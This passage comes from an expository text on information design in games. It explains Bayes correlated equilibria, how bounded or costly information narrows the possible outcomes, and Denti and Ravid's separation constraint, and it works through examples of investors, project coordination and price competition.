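*p_B* ≤ *p_G*/2 + *ε*(*r_G* + *r_B*).

The right-hand side now depends on how often they invest together. Investment is highest when both always invest in the good state and, in the bad state, either both invest or neither does, so that *r_B* = *p_B*. With a bonus of 0.1, each can then invest up to two thirds of the time in the bad state, compared with half for a lone investor.

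If *ε* is negative, so that each investor loses a little when the other also invests, the investors should make their mistakes at different times. The table gives the highest possible *p_B* when both always invest in the good state.

| Investments in the bad state | Bonus of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 0.667 | 0.364 |
| Are independent | 0.641 | 0.385 |
| Coincide as rarely as possible | 0.625 | 0.400 |

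An outcome must therefore record the players' actions jointly. If two investors each invest in all good states and 65% of bad ones, and each gets a bonus of 0.1 when both invest, they could be obeying a shared signal but not independent signals. For the same reason, Bergemann and Morris find that a designer who wants more investment should inform the investors publicly when there is a bonus for investing together and privately when there is a penalty.

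### What the representation gains and loses

The obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities that make up the outcome. In the two-investor game, an outcome is a list of eight numbers, one for each combination of two actions and a state. The numbers must be nonnegative, satisfy four obedience inequalities and, in each state, add up to the prior probability of that state. In Ann and Bob's game, where each can fund A, fund B or stay in the market, there are 18 numbers and 12 obedience inequalities. An analyst can use linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, to find the highest or lowest value of an average, such as the average number of investors or a seller's average revenue.

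Unlike a search through outcomes, a search through signals has no natural end, because an adviser could always add another grade of report. Even with the signals fixed, the equilibrium conditions are not linear, because they contain products of the players' choice probabilities. Aumann noted that correlated equilibria are computationally simpler than Nash equilibria for this reason. *Information design in multi-stage games* extends the approach of describing equilibria by their outcomes to games in which players act and learn over several stages.

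This description is simple, but the outcome does not identify the signals or what anyone paid for them. The investor with three reports expects a payoff of 0.125 before paying for advice, and zero if she gets no advice and stays out. The outcome would be the same whether her adviser worked for free or charged her 0.12.

The theorem also guarantees only that some equilibrium produces the outcome. In the example with a bonus of 0.1, the two investors share a signal and invest in two thirds of bad states. An investor who hears "invest" is 60% sure that the state is good, and expects zero from investing if the other invests too, but an average loss of 0.1 if the other stays out. The same signal therefore supports a second equilibrium in which neither ever invests. A designer who fears that the players will settle on the worse equilibrium can't rely on recommendations alone, and the revelation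 principle no longer applies.

### When players know at least, or at most, so much

A BCE allows players to know anything from nothing to everything, but an analyst may be able to narrow that range. Suppose the analyst knows that the lone investor has a free report that names the true state 80% of the time, but not whether she knows more. Obedience must then hold separately after each report, which is a stricter requirement. In bad states, she gets a mistaken "good" report 20% of the time and may invest on it. After a "bad" report, further advice could persuade her to invest in at most another 10% of bad states. She can therefore invest in at most 30% of bad states, down from 50%. She must also invest in at least 40% of good states, where previously the minimum was zero. A report that was right only 60% of the time would change nothing, because it would never persuade her to invest by itself.

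Brooks, Du and Haberman (2024), in *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information*, study the opposite restriction, a cap on what players can know. They call an outcome feasible if players could produce it from some permitted set of signals by following any rule, even one against their interests. Their main result is the condition under which the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that are both feasible and obedient. A cap that meets this condition rules out some outcomes as infeasible but doesn't change the incentive constraints.

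The condition is necessary because players may be unwilling to ignore what they know. Suppose the only permitted signal tells the investor the state exactly. She could still always invest in the good state and invest half the time in the bad one, so that outcome is feasible, and it is also obedient. But she would never choose it, because she can see when the state is bad. If every garbling of the exact signal is also permitted, she can have a vaguer signal that produces this outcome and be content to follow it. Brooks and colleagues' condition, individual garbling completeness, is weaker than permitting every garbling. It requires that whenever players could each add noise to their own permitted signals, some permitted set of signals lets them reproduce the result without anyone wanting to go back to the original signal.

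A cap on how closely actions can track the state meets the condition. One measure of this is total variation, the sum of |*P*(*a*, *θ*) − *P*(*a*)*π*(*θ*)| over all actions and states, where *P*(*a*) is the overall probability of the actions *a*. It is zero when the actions are independent of the state. For the lone investor it equals the difference between *p_G* and *p_B*, so a cap of 0.2 requires *p_G* − *p_B* ≤ 0.2. Obedience still requires *p_B* ≤ *p_G*/2. Together, the two constraints limit her to investing at most 40% of the time in the good state and 20% in the bad state, which reduces the highest overall probability of investment from 0.75 to 0.30.

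Brooks and colleagues work through a game in which two players decide whether to attack. Attacking yields 0.75 in one state and -1.25 in the other, with both states equally likely, and each attacker gets 0.5 less if the other attacks too. With no cap, the probability that both attack is at most 4/7. A cap below 6/7 lowers this maximum, and a cap of 3/7 lowers it to 2/7.

A cap based on total variation keeps the problem linear. Brooks and colleagues show that a cap based on mutual information, or on any other f-divergence, also meets their condition and leaves a convex set of outcomes. These caps limit only what the players' actions jointly reveal about the state. Even with a cap of zero, the players can receive correlated signals like those in Aumann's game of chicken.

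## Which outcomes can arise when information must be paid for

Some obedient outcomes depend on advice that nobody would pay for. In one, the lone investor invests as often as possible, in every good state and half of the bad ones. The recommendation to invest leaves her indifferent between investing and staying out, so she would lose nothing by always staying out. She therefore won't buy the advice at any positive price, and without it she never invests.

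Denti and Ravid show that an outcome can arise in equilibrium under a flexible information technology with a monotone cost if and only if it satisfies obedience and separation. They call such an outcome a separated Bayes correlated equilibrium, or separated BCE. The same theorem gives the range of players' possible payoffs after subtracting the cost of information.

### The separation constraint

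Suppose player *i* takes action *aᵢ* with positive probability. The outcome then determines what the player believes, on average, when taking it:

*P*(*a₋ᵢ*, *θ* | *aᵢ*) = *P*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) / *P*(*aᵢ*).

This is a belief about the other players' actions as well as the state, because both affect the payoff. Let *BR*(*aᵢ*) be the set of actions that are best responses to this belief. Obedience says that *aᵢ* belongs to *BR*(*aᵢ*). Separation says that for any two actions *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* that the player uses,

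if *P*(· | *aᵢ*) ≠ *P*(· | *bᵢ*), then *BR*(*aᵢ*) and *BR*(*bᵢ*) have no action in common.

For the lone investor, the obedient outcomes form the triangle *p_B* ≤ *p_G*/2, where *p_G* and *p_B* are her probabilities of investing in the good and the bad state. On the edge *p_B* = *p_G*/2, she believes the good state has probability 2/3 whenever she invests, so staying out is also a best response. Staying out is a best response when she stays out too, and she holds a different belief then, so these outcomes fail separation. The exception is the corner where she never invests, because she uses only one action there. Everywhere else in the triangle, each action she takes is her only best response when she takes it, so separation rules out no other outcomes.

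The constraint therefore hardly matters for this investor. Advice that recommends investing 48% of the time when the state is bad, instead of 50%, is worth 0.01 to her and leads her to invest with overall probability 0.74. A government that wants as much investment as possible can get as close to 0.75 as it likes, but it can't reach 0.75 if she has to pay anything for the advice.

In a game, a player may also pay to learn what others will do. Denti and Ravid give an example with no uncertain state, in which two players each choose left or right. Each gets 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Suppose both choose left with probability 1/2, and each of the other three combinations has probability 1/6. A player who chooses left assigns probability 3/4 to the other having chosen left, and a player who chooses right assigns it probability 1/2. The outcome is obedient, but left is a best response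 to both beliefs. Each player's expected payoff is 1/3, the same as from always choosing left, so neither gains anything from a signal about when to choose right. If they instead both choose left half the time and both choose right the other half, each action is the only best response to its belief, and the outcome is separated.

Separation allows a player to be indifferent between actions, provided that the player holds the same belief when taking each of them. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability, independently of the other. Both are indifferent between the two faces, but each has the same belief about the opponent when showing heads as when showing tails, so neither needs to buy information. Denti and Ravid note that when there is only one possible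 state, every Nash equilibrium of the base game is separated, including the mixed ones. They also show that every base game has at least one separated BCE. A technology whose menus contain only useless experiments, all free, is flexible and monotone, and the resulting game has an equilibrium.

### Why paying players satisfy it

Obedience is as necessary for purchased information as for free information. Separation comes from the decision about what to buy.

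Suppose that in some equilibrium Ann uses two actions, *a* and *b*, that reveal different beliefs, and that an action *c* (possibly *a* or *b* itself) is a best response to both beliefs. Since players pay only for information they use, we can treat her experiment as one that recommends an action.

Flexibility lets her merge the reports "*a*" and "*b*" into one and take *c* when she gets the merged report. Her expected payoff before costs does not fall, because *c* is at least as good as *a* after the report "*a*" and at least as good as *b* after "*b*". But the merged experiment is strictly less informative, since "*a*" and "*b*" used to leave her with different beliefs, so by strict monotonicity it costs strictly less. Bob can't see the switch and goes on acting as he did. She therefore gains by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

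### Prices that support a separated outcome

The converse requires a technology for every separated BCE. With one player, we can put on the menu the experiment that recommends her actions with the probabilities in the outcome, along with all its garblings, and leave everything else off. For the cost, we can use

*C* = *c* Σ*_θ* Var(*p*(*θ*)),

where *p*(*θ*) is her belief in state *θ* after the signal and *c* is a positive number. This is a posterior-separable cost. It is zero for a useless experiment and strictly higher for a strictly more informative one, so the technology is flexible and monotone. What remains is to find a *c* small enough that she buys the whole experiment and not a noisier version.

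The adviser who says "yes" in 90% of good states and 20% of bad ones gives the investor a "yes" with probability 0.55. She is then 82% sure that the state is good. After a "no", she is 11% sure. The advice is worth 0.125 to her and costs 0.049 at *c* = 0.2. The table shows what happens if she buys less information.

| What she buys instead | Payoff she gives up | Cost she saves |
|---|---|---|
| A version that changes 10% of "yes" answers to "no" | 0.0125 | 0.0098 |
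| A version that changes 10% of "no" answers to "yes" | 0.0375 | 0.0083 |
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.049 |

She loses more than she saves in each case, and the same is true of every other garbling. Any *c* up to 0.22 would also work.

Separation guarantees that such a *c* exists. Let *δ* be the smallest loss a player can suffer by taking an action that is not a best response to the recommendation she received. Suppose she buys a garbling in which one signal mixes several recommendations, and takes action *d* after that signal. By separation, *d* can be a best response to at most one of the beliefs in the mixture. If *m* is the probability that this signal arises from any of the other recommendations, she loses at least *δm*. The mixing also brings her beliefs closer together, which lowers the cost by at most 2*cm*, because the squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2. So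 if *c* is below *δ*/2, no garbling is worth buying. Without separation, the player could merge two different beliefs and lose nothing, so merging them would leave her better off under this formula however small *c* was.

With several players, chance draws the state and then a list of recommended actions, one for each player, with the probabilities given by the outcome. It is as though a mediator put the list in a sealed file and let each player pay to read their own line, or a noisy copy of it. A player's purchase does not change the file. If the others read their lines and obey, each player faces a one-person problem like the investor's, with the contents of the file as part of the state. If two of a player's actions reveal the same belief, however, the file must contain a single recommendation for both, and the player chooses between them at random, in the outcome's proportions. With separate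 recommendations, the player would save money by not finding out which of the two was in the file.

Denti and Ravid's own proof extends Denti's earlier one-player construction and lets them set the total cost at different levels for the same outcome. The theorem still holds if every experiment has to be on the menu, since a prohibitive price works as well as leaving an experiment out. Real prices may look nothing like these constructed ones. The theorem shows only that some prices would work, so an observer who sees a separated BCE can't rule out rational inattention without knowing something about costs.

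### Ann and Bob's two projects

In Ann and Bob's game, separation restricts the possible outcomes much more. Projects A and B are equally likely to be the better one, and the two investors always receive the same payoff.

| | Bob funds A | Bob funds B | Bob stays in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann funds A** | 2 if A is better, 1 if B is better | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann funds B** | 0 | 2 if B is better, 1 if A is better | 0 |
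| **Ann stays in the market** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every perfectly coordinated outcome, in which both investors always do the same thing, is obedient, however poorly their choices match the state. When Ann funds A, she knows that Bob is funding A too, so she gets at least 1 and would get 0 from anything else. The same holds when she funds B. When she stays in the market, so does Bob, and she gets 0 whatever she does. The investors could fund the worse project every time, since each would get 1 and neither could do better by switching alone.

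How they use the market determines whether such an outcome is separated. If they always fund one project or the other, *BR*(A) contains only A and *BR*(B) contains only B, so the outcome is separated, even if they always fund the worse project. In that case, at some prices, both would pay to learn which project is worse, because each expects the other to fund it.

Separation fails if the investors sometimes fund a project and sometimes stay in the market. All three actions are best responses when Ann expects Bob to stay in the market, and funding a project is also her best response when she expects him to fund it. If they always stay in the market, each uses only one action, so the outcome is separated. A perfectly coordinated outcome is therefore separated exactly when the investors always or never stay in the market.

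For example, suppose both investors read a newsletter that prints "wait" half the time, whatever the state, and otherwise names the better project. If both follow it, each has an expected payoff of 1. Ann could instead buy a coarser edition that prints "A" wherever the full one prints "wait". When the full edition prints "wait", Bob waits, so Ann gets 0 from funding A, just as she would from waiting. The coarser edition earns her as much and costs less, and Bob could make the same saving. Two investors can therefore move in and out of the market together if they follow free news, but not if they are rationally inattentive and have to pay for their information.

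Funding a project never pays less than staying in the market, so Ann obeys a recommendation to stay there only if she is certain that Bob is there too. Every obedient outcome in which an investor uses the market some of the time, but not always, therefore fails separation in the same way, even if coordination is imperfect. The result depends on an exact tie between funding and staying in the market when Bob stays there. If the market paid a guaranteed 0.01, staying would be Ann's only best response when Bob stays, and every perfectly coordinated outcome would be separated.

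### Information sold only as a package

The argument against the newsletter assumes that Ann can buy the coarser edition and that it costs less. Suppose instead that the publisher sells only the full edition, for 0.3. Without it, Ann's best choice is to fund the same project every time. If she always funds A, Bob joins her a quarter of the time, only when A is better, so she expects 0.5. With the newsletter she expects 1, so she buys it. When the newsletter's advice is "wait", she is indifferent and may as well wait. Bob is in the same position, so moving in and out of the market together is now an equilibrium, even though both pay for their information. Ann values the newsletter as a whole, although being able to tell "wait" from "A" is worth nothing to her.

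Separation can also fail if coarser editions exist but are no cheaper. For example, if every edition is free, Ann has no reason to prefer a coarser one.

More generally, the mediator's free recommendations can produce any obedient outcome. A menu with these recommendations as its only experiment is not flexible, but its cost is monotone because there is no other experiment to compare. If the menu also includes every garbling for free, it is flexible, but its cost is not strictly monotone. Obedience is therefore the only restriction on behaviour if either requirement is dropped.

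Separation is plausible for attention, since readers can skip any detail that won't affect what they do. It is less plausible when the information comes from a laboratory that offers a fixed panel of tests, or from a consultant who writes the same report for every client.

The later, retitled version, which Denti dates April 2025, puts more weight on this distinction than the 2023 text, which began with rational inattention and dealt with other technologies in a short remark. In Ravid's summary, obedience is the only robust prediction about behaviour across all technologies, and separation is an additional prediction for flexible ones. Someone who doubts that players can acquire information in any form they like can therefore still use the obedience result. The newer version also adds applications to informational simplicity and to mechanisms with aftermarkets, where participants can trade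 again.

### Earlier work on the question

Economists who take players' information as given can argue that, at suitable prices, the players would have bought exactly that information. Hurkens and Vulkan (1999) examined this argument in *Endogenous Information Structures*. In their model, a player buys a partition, which sorts the states into groups so that the player can't tell apart states in the same group, and then plays the game. They compared the equilibria with those of a game in which players have the same partitions from the start.

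The defence is fully valid only when purchases are secret and everyone acts at the same time, as in the games considered here. If players act in turn, secrecy can create extra equilibria. Hurkens and Vulkan describe a market that firms can enter after researching demand. When a firm enters unexpectedly, the others infer that it found strong demand, and they compete harder. Firms that fear this reaction may stay out of a profitable market even if research costs almost nothing.

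Some equilibria disappear when purchases are visible. Suppose that after a firm buys some research, play could continue in a way that makes it money or in a way that loses it money. If a different purchase would have guaranteed that the firm broke even, it would not have bought this research expecting a loss. The other players can therefore take the purchase as a sign that the firm expects the profitable continuation.

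Hurkens and Vulkan assume only that a finer partition costs at least as much as a coarser one, so their players may hold information they don't use, and the case in which the defence succeeds does not conflict with separation. Under strict monotonicity and flexibility, the defence works only for information in which every distinction affects what its owner should do.

Caplin and Dean (2015) developed a test of whether one person's choices in several decision problems are consistent with costly learning. As Denti and Ravid explain, the test combines obedience with a condition called "no improving attention cycles", which requires that the person could not raise her total payoff by using the information from one problem in another. Suppose that someone picks the better of two projects 90% of the time when a correct choice pays 1, but only 60% of the time when it pays 10. Her expected total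 is 0.9 + 6 = 6.9, but swapping the two pieces of research would raise it to 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 at the same total cost, so no cost function can explain her behaviour. Denti and Ravid consider a single base game, so there is no second problem to swap information with. Caplin and Dean do not need separation because they allow more informative experiments to cost no extra.

Lipman and Srivastava had arrived at a similar condition in 1990, when they asked which of Aumann's correlated equilibria players could reach by buying information about an event that does not affect payoffs. They assumed that players buy partitions and all rank the partitions' costs in the same way. Unlike Caplin and Dean's condition, which makes comparisons across decision problems, theirs makes comparisons across players. They did not allow for an uncertain state that affects payoffs, or require more informative signals to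 cost strictly more.

The separation constraint comes from Denti (2021), *Costly monitoring in signaling games*. In these games, a sender who knows the state takes an action, and a receiver can pay to learn about that action before responding. Denti characterises the equilibria that can arise under some strictly monotone cost, using the same merging argument. If one response is optimal after two signals that carry different information, the receiver could merge them and reduce his cost. In one of Denti's examples, the receiver is indifferent among his responses whatever the sender does. He could respond differently to each action if he saw it for free, but his response can't depend on the action if he has to pay to see it.

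Denti's theorem also requires that the receiver never pay for a signal that could arise only from behaviour he does not expect. Denti illustrates this condition with Cho and Kreps's beer-quiche game. The sender is surly with probability 0.9 and otherwise a wimp. Surly senders prefer beer for breakfast and wimps prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding a duel, and the receiver wants to duel only with a wimp. If the receiver can see the breakfast for free, there is an equilibrium in which both types have quiche, because anyone who had beer would face a duel. If he has to pay to look, he won't check for beer that he expects nobody to drink, so he can't carry out the threat to duel anyone who drinks it. Denti shows that surly senders then have beer in every equilibrium. The condition isn't needed in Ann and Bob's game, because chance determines everything they can pay to learn about.

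## When paying for information narrows the predictions

Having to pay for advice rules out only one edge of the lone investor's triangle of outcomes, but in Ann and Bob's game it rules out every outcome in which an investor uses the market sometimes but not always. Denti and Ravid prove that the lone investor's case is typical. For generic payoffs, the separated BCEs are dense in the set of BCEs, meaning that every obedient outcome has separated outcomes arbitrarily close to it.

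We define "generic" with the players, actions, states and prior held fixed, so a base game is just a list of payoffs. Ann and Bob's game has 2 × 9 × 2 = 36 payoffs, one for each combination of player, action pair and state, so we can treat it as a point in 36-dimensional space. A claim is generic if the points where it fails, together with the limits of such points, have zero volume. If all 36 payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the claim would fail with probability zero.

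An observer can only estimate, with some error, how often players take each action in each state. In a generic game, the observer therefore can't tell whether the players bought their information or already had it. A researcher who wants to show that inattentive people look for particular kinds of information must assume something about the cost of information or rely on special features of the payoffs. The same result means that if an analyst has calculated the highest average investment for players whose information is given, players who buy their information can get arbitrarily close to that maximum.

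### Ties with one player and with two

Separation fails only when a player is indifferent between actions. When there is only one player, the theorem follows because a small change in payoffs breaks any tie. For generic payoffs, every action that isn't strictly dominated is the only best response to some belief, so there is an outcome in which the player uses all of these actions, each only when it is strictly better than every other action. Because obedience is linear, mixing a little of this outcome into any other obedient outcome turns every weak preference into a strict one.

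For example, we can start with the outcome that leaves the lone investor indifferent whenever she invests. If we mix in 4% of the outcome in which she knows the state, she strictly prefers to follow the advice she receives.

With two players, ties can survive a change in payoffs because the other player's behaviour adjusts. Suppose the winner in matching pennies gets 1 and the loser 0, and we raise the first player's payoff from matching on heads to 1.1. In the new equilibrium, the opponent shows heads only 47.6% of the time, which makes the first player indifferent again, since 0.476 × 1.1 ≈ 0.524 × 1. Denti and Ravid point out that every game close to matching pennies has a single correlated equilibrium, in which both players randomize and are indifferent. The equilibrium is still separated, but the theorem needs a different proof because there is no tie-free outcome to mix in.

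### The proof for several players

The proof first shows that for any BCE, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs makes that same outcome separated. In Denti and Ravid's game of choosing left or right, one outcome failed separation because left was a best response whether the probability that the other player had chosen left was 3/4 or 1/2. If we pay each player an extra 0.01 for choosing right, right becomes the only best response at 1/2, and left remains the only one at 3/4.

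A flat bonus is not always enough, so the general proof uses bonuses that depend on the state and the other players' actions. It orders the player's different beliefs so that no belief is an average of earlier ones. For each belief, there is a bonus whose expected value is positive at that belief and zero or negative at the earlier ones. If the bonuses for earlier beliefs are small enough, each belief's own bonus has the highest expected value at that belief. Actions that reveal the same belief get the same bonus, so any ties between them, which separation allows, can remain.

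The outcome is now separated, but in a slightly different game, so the second part of the proof extends the result to the original game. A finite list of polynomial inequalities in payoffs and probabilities describes which outcomes are separated BCEs of which games. Using methods that Lawrence Blume and William Zame had applied to other kinds of equilibrium, Denti and Ravid show that the set of separated BCEs and their limits changes continuously with payoffs, except in a closed set of games with zero volume. For all other games, if an outcome is separated in games arbitrarily close to the original, the original game has separated outcomes arbitrarily close to that outcome.

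### A test for the exceptions

The exceptions come from ties that occur in every BCE. In 1997, Roger Myerson introduced the term "jeopardization" for such ties in games without an uncertain state, and Denti and Ravid extend it. One action jeopardizes another if, in every BCE, the first is also a best response whenever the player takes the second. Every action jeopardizes itself and any action that never does better than it, whatever the state and the other players' actions. But in matching pennies, heads and tails jeopardize each other even though each is sometimes worse than the other. Myerson showed how to find these ties by linear programming.

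A tie matters for separation only if the actions reveal different beliefs. To check this, Denti and Ravid define a minimally mixed BCE. It gives positive probability to every combination of actions and state that has positive probability in some BCE. Two actions also reveal different beliefs in it if they do so in some BCE that uses both. The mediator can give a single recommendation to mix between two actions only if they reveal the same belief. The BCE is called minimally mixed because it gives the mediator as few chances as possible to do this.

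Denti and Ravid prove that these three statements are equivalent:

- The separated BCEs are dense in the set of BCEs.
- At least one minimally mixed BCE is separated.
- If two actions reveal different beliefs in some BCE, no single action jeopardizes both.

The third statement implies the first by an argument like the one for the lone investor. If we average two BCEs, a tie at an action they both use remains only if it was present in both, while a tie at an action only one of them uses can remain. By averaging enough BCEs, we can therefore get one with only the unavoidable ties. Mixing a little of it into any other BCE removes that BCE's avoidable ties too. If no unavoidable tie connects two different beliefs, the mixture is separated.

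The test also explains why separation either hardly matters or rules out almost everything. Minimally mixed BCEs are typical, since mixing an arbitrarily small amount of one into any BCE gives a minimally mixed BCE, except possibly at a few particular weights. They also stay minimally mixed under small changes that keep them obedient. So if the separated BCEs are dense in even one small region of the BCE set, that region contains a BCE that is both separated and minimally mixed, and one such BCE is enough to make the separated BCEs dense everywhere. Otherwise they are nowhere dense, which means that every region of the BCE set, however small, contains a smaller region with no separated BCEs. An abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar* states the same result but calls separated BCEs "Blackwell correlated equilibria".

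### Two games that fail the test

In Ann and Bob's game, funding project A is never worse than staying in the market, so it jeopardizes both actions. When the investors move in and out of the market together, these two actions reveal different beliefs, so the game fails the test and its separated BCEs are nowhere dense.

If the market loses 0.01 instead of paying 0, funding a project is strictly better than staying in the market, so no BCE uses the market. The outcomes that had failed separation now fail obedience. In one of the remaining outcomes, both investors always fund the same project, A half the time and B half the time. Each action is then the only best response, so mixing a little of this outcome into any other BCE makes that BCE separated. A guaranteed gain of 0.01 in the market would also remove the tie, so a small change in either direction makes the separated BCEs dense.

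Exceptions can occur even when no action is weakly dominated, meaning never better than another action and sometimes worse. Denti and Ravid give an example that also has no uncertain state, and in which no player gets the same payoff from two different pairs of actions. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 8, 8 | 3, 7 | 2, 6 |
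| ***b*** | 7, 3 | 5, 1 | 0, 5 |
| ***c*** | 6, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, both players choose *a*. In the other, each player independently chooses *b* or *c* with equal probability. The BCEs are these two equilibria and all the outcomes in which a shared signal selects between them. Against an opponent who mixes equally between *b* and *c*, all three actions give a payoff of 2.5. A player can therefore always choose *a* without losing anything, so nobody would pay to see the signal, and the two Nash equilibria are the only separated BCEs.

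The exception again depends on an exact tie. If we lower both players' payoff of 3 to 2.99, *a* yields only 2.495 against the mixture, and players could be willing to pay for the signal. If we raise it to 3.01, *a* becomes the better reply and the mixed equilibrium disappears.

### Price competition

In Bertrand competition, where firms set prices and customers buy from the cheapest, separation can rule out the customer's best BCE. Suppose a customer values an item at 4, and two firms can each make it at the same unknown cost, which is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Each firm names a price of 0, 1, 2 or 3, or declines to sell, and a coin toss decides ties.

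If the firms learn the cost for free, both can charge 0 when the cost is 0 and decline when it is 10. This outcome is obedient, because a firm that raised its price would lose the sale. It is also the best BCE for the customer, because the firms make every worthwhile sale and no others, and neither can earn less than zero on average when it can always decline.

But the firms would not pay for this information. Each earns nothing when it charges 0, and it could also earn nothing by declining every time. The same problem arises in every BCE in which a firm sometimes charges 0. When it does, it must be certain that the cost is 0, or it would do better to decline, and that its rival is charging 0, or it would do better to charge 1. It then earns nothing whatever it does, so the action it takes under a different belief is just as good. So neither firm ever charges 0 in a separated BCE, and the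 customer always pays at least 1.

Both firms can charge 1 when the cost is 0 and decline when it is 10. Each firm's profit then depends on knowing the cost, so buying that information would be worthwhile if its price were low enough. The customer's loss depends on the gap between the prices firms can set. If firms could set prices in hundredths, they could charge 0.01 when the cost is 0, and the customer would lose very little.

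### Whether economic games are generic

The price example is not generic, because a firm that makes no sale earns nothing whatever price it set. Auctions often have the same feature, since all losing bids may earn the same payoff. Changing the values and costs in such a model does not remove these ties, because they come from the rules. The theorem covers almost all lists of payoffs, but these games may all belong to the tiny set it leaves out.

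In games with several stages, ties also arise because some plans differ only in moves that are never made. Suppose a firm's plan specifies whether it will enter a market and what it will charge if it does. All plans to stay out give the firm the same payoff, whatever price they include. If we changed those payoffs separately, they would no longer describe a game in which the firm sets a price only after entering.

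Denti and Ravid acknowledge both problems. They say their notion of genericity is the most common one for games in which everyone acts at once, but also the most permissive. It makes auctions and oligopolies non-generic, and they consider it inappropriate when the base game summarises a dynamic one. Such models are common in economics. In *Competing to Commit*, for example, two firms offer the same good to a customer who pays an entropy cost to take in their offers. This model is also outside Denti and Ravid's framework because the customer learns about the firms' actions.

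A game with this kind of structure may well pass the test, so an analyst has to apply it. Denti and Ravid consider investors who decide whether to attack a distressed financial institution, which fails if enough of them attack. No investor can change the result alone when all the others act together. If a shared signal leads either everyone or nobody to attack, each investor strictly prefers to go along with the others. Any BCE becomes separated when a little of this outcome is mixed in, so separation hardly matters here despite the game's structure.

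When a game fails the test, the analyst must also believe that the ties are exact. Denti and Ravid recommend using separation only when the analyst is certain of the game's structure, and they leave it out of their own policy analysis as a precaution.

A near-tie can still narrow the predictions if the analyst knows something about prices. Suppose the market pays Ann and Bob 0.01, and they follow the newsletter that prints "wait" half the time. The outcome is now separated. But with a coarser edition that printed "A" instead of "wait", Ann would lose only 0.01 half the time, or 0.005 on average. She buys the full edition only if it costs at most 0.005 more than the coarser one. An analyst who knows that the price difference is larger can rule out the outcome, even though it satisfies both constraints.

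## What players are left with after paying

In most games, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the players bought their information or already had it. Payoffs may still differ between the two cases, because players who buy information must subtract its cost. The other half of Denti and Ravid's theorem describes how much they can have left after paying.

### The range of payoffs

A player's gross value is the expected payoff from an outcome before information costs:

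gross value = Σ *P*(*a*, *θ*) *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*).

The uninformed value is the most the player could get with one fixed action and no information, while the state and the other players' actions stay as they are in the outcome:

uninformed value = max*_b* Σ *P*(*a*, *θ*) *uᵢ*(*b*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*).

Suppose the lone investor learns the state exactly and invests only when it is good. Her gross value is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Without information, she would lose 0.25 on average by always investing and get 0 by staying out, so her uninformed value is 0.

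Denti and Ravid prove that in any separated BCE, a player's payoff after paying for information can be anything from the uninformed value up to, but not including, the gross value. If the two values are equal, the player's payoff is that shared value. The investor can therefore end up with anything from 0 to just under 0.25.

A player can guarantee herself the uninformed value by choosing an uninformative experiment, which is free, and taking her best fixed action. The other players don't see what she buys, so they carry on as before. She can't end up with more than the gross value, because costs are never negative. If the gross value is higher than the uninformed value, she must be using an informative experiment. Under a strictly monotone cost, that experiment costs something, so she ends up with strictly less than the gross value.

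We can show that every payoff in the range is possible by adapting the earlier price list, which charged *c* times the variance of the player's beliefs. If *c* is small enough, she buys the whole experiment and keeps almost all of its value. We then add the same fixed fee to the price of every informative experiment. This doesn't change which of them she prefers, so she still buys the whole experiment as long as the total price is no more than its value to her. For the investor with full information, the variance charge at *c* = 0.02 is 0.01, so a fixed fee of 0.14 leaves her with 0.10 and a fee of 0.24 leaves her with nothing.

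Only unusual prices leave a player with the lowest payoff in the range, her uninformed value. Every vaguer report on the menu must cost at least as much as it is worth to her, or she would buy it. The variance charge alone can't hold the investor to that payoff, because she switches to a vaguer report once the full one costs more than 0.125.

If the technology need not be flexible and monotone, the range also includes the gross value itself, since useful information may then be free.

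Computer scientists who study games also compare these two values. A coarse correlated equilibrium is an outcome in which no player's gross value is below their uninformed value, so nobody would rather commit to a fixed action before hearing a recommendation. Every obedient outcome meets this condition, but so do some outcomes that are not obedient. Suppose Ann and Bob coordinate on the better project 90% of the time, and the rest of the time Bob funds A while Ann's signal recommends the market. Ann gets 1.8 by following her signal and at most 1.05 from any fixed action, so she would pay for the signal. But she would disobey it whenever it recommended the market, because Bob funds A in those cases.

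### Why the gap needs other players

With one player, the lowest possible payoff is generically the same whether information is bought or given. The investor's uninformed value depends only on the prior, so it is 0 in every outcome. When information is given, she may receive none, in which case she also gets 0.

With several players, a player's uninformed value depends on what the others do, and they may need information to do it. In Denti and Ravid's game of matching left or right, suppose the players both choose left half the time and both choose right the other half. Each has a gross value of 1. A player who could not see the signal would match half the time and get 0 on average, so each could spend all or almost all of their gross value on seeing it. Having to pay for signals does not change the lowest possible payoff in this game, because players with no information can toss separate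 coins and also get 0.

Ann and Bob's game changes if the market loses a little, say 0.01, so that neither ever uses it. Suppose both always fund the worse project, so each earns 1 before paying for information. Without information, Ann would fund the same project every time and meet Bob there half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. So at some prices, each pays 0.5 to learn which project is worse and is left with 0.5.

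Neither player can end up with less than 0.5. Whatever Bob does, he funds one of the two projects, so either "always fund A" or "always fund B" would match his choice and give Ann at least 1. The average payoffs from these two plans therefore add up to at least 1, so the better plan must give her at least 0.5.

If the investors already have their information, the lowest possible payoff is 0.6. Let *m* be the probability that they fund different projects. They always get the same payoff as each other, and it is at least 1 whenever they fund the same project, so each expects at least 1 − *m*. Obedience also means that neither can gain by always doing the opposite of what their signal recommends. An investor who did this alone would join the other's project whenever the two would have split up. Each time, switching would earn 2 for one of the investors and 1 for the other, so the expected payoff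 from switching, averaged over the two investors, is 1.5*m*. Each investor must therefore expect at least the larger of 1 − *m* and 1.5*m*, which is smallest at *m* = 0.4, where both equal 0.6. They get exactly 0.6 if they split up 40% of the time and otherwise fund the worse project together.

Each investor's worst-case payoff is therefore 0.5 if they buy information and 0.6 if they are given it. In the 0.5 case, they know exactly which project is worse and would keep the full payoff of 1 if that knowledge were free. Free information lowers their payoffs only if it is poor enough that they sometimes choose different projects.

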